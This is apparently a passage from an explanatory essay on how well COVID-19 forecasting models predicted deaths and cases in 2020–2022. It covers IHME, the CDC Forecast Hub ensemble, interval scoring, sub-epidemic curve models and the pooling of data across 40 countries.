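The last two rows are best read together because a model that always predicts a decline would score 0% before the peak and 100% after it. The Los Alamos results lean toward this pattern. The Texas figures in these rows cover only four peaks. The Texas model forecast no peak in the four summer waves, so its average error in peak dates excludes those waves, which were its clearest failures.

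Only IHME had published enough past forecasts of hospital use to test. Across 12 state peaks, its forecasts for the next four weeks were wrong by 89% on average, about twice the error for deaths. This could be because errors in deaths compounded with errors in the ratio of admissions to deaths, though IHME changed both its model and its ratios during the period.

The test cannot show whether another method would have beaten IHME in March. The other three groups released their first forecasts between 2 and 14 April, and Dautel and colleagues left out New York because it had peaked before most of the models existed.

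### Combining forecasts of deaths

Combining models may help if single models are unreliable. In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams every week and combined them into an ensemble forecast. For much of the pandemic, the ensemble's central forecast was the median of the teams' central forecasts, and the limits of its intervals were the medians of the teams' limits.

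Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models on weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead, from late April 2020 to October 2021. Their measure rewards intervals that are narrow but still contain the count. For a single interval, the score is:

score = width + (2/α) × distance from the interval to the count

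A 95% interval's score is its width plus 40 points for each death by which the reported count falls outside it. Lower scores are better. Suppose a state reports 310 deaths. An interval of 100 to 300 scores 200 + 40 × 10, or 600, while a wider interval of 50 to 400 scores 350. If the state reports 250 deaths, the narrower interval scores 200 and the wider one still scores 350. The weighted interval score combines the scores of several intervals with the error of the central forecast.

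The ensemble scored 39% better than a baseline that repeated the latest week's count, and its 95% intervals contained the reported deaths 90% of the time. IHME's later hybrid model scored 21% better than the baseline, and its intervals contained the reported deaths 59% of the time. Nine of the other models did no better than the baseline. The ensemble rarely gave the best forecast for a particular state and week, but it was the only model that beat the baseline in every location.

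The ensemble was less successful when the trend changed. In the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined closely, its forecasts were generally too low while deaths were rising and too high while deaths were falling. Forecasts that lag behind the epidemic show this pattern, and they keep rising after the real peak. In waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of the death counts.

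The Hub's forecasts also avoided the hardest part of IHME's task, which was predicting the whole decline before it began. The ensemble covered only the next four weeks, with new forecasts each week. Across all teams, errors were still about 76% larger at four weeks than at one. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors at that range were about three to four times as large as at one week.

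Cramer and colleagues warned that judging models only on the weeks when the trend turned could reward a model that regularly predicts dramatic changes, because the test would leave out the weeks when the model was wrong. The 30-day rule benefits from the same weakness.

### Why cases were harder to forecast

Forecasters could use reported cases as an early signal of deaths, but they had no equally clear signal for cases. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases and found that they performed much worse than forecasts of deaths. Only seven teams' models beat the baseline at state level.

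As the winter wave began in November 2020, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the states' case counts, even in forecasts one week ahead. Coverage was similarly poor as the Delta and Omicron variants spread. The CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021.

Lopez and colleagues used estimates of the reproduction number to sort the weeks into rises, peaks, declines and lows. Most models scored worst during rises and declines and better around peaks and lows. Cases change little from week to week near a peak, so even a forecast of no change comes close, and the better scores there do not mean the models were good at predicting peaks.

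The direction of the forecasts is more informative. Forecasts that clearly predicted an increase were most common for the peak weeks, so many teams expected cases to keep rising just as they were about to stop, even if the errors were modest.

*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues, 2024) compared models' four-week forecasts of US cases from July 2020 to January 2022. About two-thirds of the models had larger percentage errors than a forecast that cases would stay the same, which was wrong by 48% on average. About a third did worse than a straight line through recent cases, which was wrong by 54%.

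The ranking of model types changed from wave to wave, so a hospital in March 2020 could not have chosen a reliable forecast by model type alone. In summer 2020, models that combined compartments with machine learning had the lowest average error, and ensembles had the highest. The following winter, the order reversed. Over the whole period, ensembles did better than the other types but did not significantly beat the two simple baselines.

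The model with the lowest error in the comparison, at 5%, made forecasts for a short period in which cases never changed direction. The next-best model had an error of 31%. A forecaster can look far more accurate by avoiding turning points than by trying to predict them.

Chharia and colleagues found that no model predicted the rapid rises, but they thought the models could predict the peak and decline of a wave that had already begun. That seems too optimistic for cases, because Lopez and colleagues found that many teams predicted further growth at the peak.

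Other methods succeeded at least once. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, a study of forecasts from early 2021, describes two models that anticipated a downturn in Polish cases. Both were microsimulations, which represent individual people instead of large groups. Their makers drew heavily on what had happened under earlier restrictions in Poland, but American forecasters had no such experience to use in March 2020.

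The same study suggests that other countries' epidemics could be an early signal for case forecasts, along with data on movement, insurance claims and web searches. It says such data had so far helped short-term forecasts only modestly.

### Curves with more than one wave

Some researchers kept curve-fitting but removed the restriction to a single peak. Chowell, Dahal and colleagues (2022), in *An ensemble n-sub-epidemic modeling framework for short-term forecasting epidemic trajectories*, treated the US epidemic as the sum of up to two overlapping smaller ones. Each follows this equation:

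daily deaths = r × C^p × (1 − C/K)

C is the cumulative number of deaths in that smaller epidemic, K is its final total and r sets its speed. The exponent p allows growth slower than exponential. If p is 1, the curve is logistic. The second epidemic starts once cumulative deaths in the first pass a threshold, which the researchers also estimate from the data. Because the two epidemics can differ in size and speed, their sum can form a plateau, a slow decline or a second, higher peak.

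The researchers fitted many versions of this model to the latest 90 days of national deaths and combined the four that fitted best after a penalty for extra parameters. They repeated this every week from April 2020 to February 2022, which gave 98 forecasts at each distance ahead. For comparison, they used ARIMA, a standard method that extends a series from its own recent values and forecast errors.

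| | Combined sub-epidemics | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in daily deaths, 10 days ahead | 513 | 467 |
| Average error in daily deaths, 20 days ahead | 539 | 529 |
| Average error in daily deaths, 30 days ahead | 580 | 592 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals, 10 days ahead | 89% | 43% |
| Coverage of 95% intervals, 20 days ahead | 89% | 55% |
| Coverage of 95% intervals, 30 days ahead | 88% | 60% |

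The new method's central forecasts were no better than ARIMA's at 10 and 20 days ahead and only slightly better at 30. The main improvement was in the prediction intervals, which gave the new method a weighted interval score about 14% better than ARIMA's at all three horizons.

Part of ARIMA's poor coverage may come from how Chowell and colleagues tested the models. They fitted them to smoothed death counts but scored them against the raw daily counts, which swing widely over each week. Intervals that suit a smoothed series are too narrow for those swings. ARIMA's coverage rose as its intervals widened further into the future, which is consistent with this explanation.

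In the forecast of 20 April 2020, close to the first peak in deaths, four versions of the model fitted the past data almost equally well. The best-fitting version predicted that deaths would decline over the next 30 days, and the second-best predicted that they would stay level. A single bell curve would have allowed only the decline. The new method's extra flexibility also allowed for a plateau, but the forecaster could not determine from the data which to expect.

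A second wave that has not yet started is even harder to forecast, because the data contain no information about its size. The tests measured errors in daily deaths, not in the date or height of a peak, so they do not show that the method predicts peaks better.

The method has since done well on mpox. *Evaluating the forecasting performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks* compared several methods on the 2022–2023 epidemic, and sub-epidemic models were the most accurate in most places, including Brazil, Spain and the United Kingdom. ARIMA did best for France, and a flexible smooth curve did best on the CDC's counts for the United States.

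### Borrowing from 40 countries

Another repair was to let many countries inform each forecast without forcing them all to follow the same course. IHME and Kriston had already done this in different ways. Lee, Lei and Mallick (2020), in *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information*, measured how much it helped. They fitted cumulative cases in 40 countries with the Richards curve:

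C = K / [1 + ξ × e^(−r(t − t₀))]^(1/ξ)

K, r and t₀ mean the same as in the logistic curve, and the extra parameter ξ changes the shape. The curve is logistic when ξ is 1 and becomes a Gompertz curve as ξ approaches zero.

Lee and colleagues compared three versions. The first fitted each country separately. The second was hierarchical, pulling each country's values toward a common average, as Kriston's model had. The third also adjusted that average for differences between countries. They withheld the last 2 to 28 days of data, which ran to 14 May 2020, and tested how well each version predicted them.

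Both hierarchical versions beat the separate fits at every forecast length, and their advantage tended to be larger for longer forecasts. Adjusting for differences between countries improved the forecasts only a little more.

This is direct evidence that borrowing can help, but the average doesn't show which countries it helped. Lee and colleagues squared the errors in case numbers, which gives large epidemics far more influence on the average. The United States had 5.6 times as many cases as Russia, the next-highest country, so the same percentage error counted about 30 times as much for the United States. The improvement could come mostly from a few large countries.

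The forecast for the United States was still much too low. On 14 May, when the country had 1,417,774 reported cases, Lee and colleagues predicted a final total of 1,760,569. They expected the count to reach 90% of that total, or about 1.58 million, on 30 May, but by then the count given by Stokes and colleagues had already passed the predicted final total.

By then many countries were well past their peaks, and American cases had peaked a month earlier. Lee and colleagues therefore had much more evidence about declines than IHME had in March. But they fitted a Richards curve, which cannot decline more slowly than a Gompertz curve, and American cases did. Using data from more countries could improve the estimates of the curve's parameters, but it could not remove this limit.
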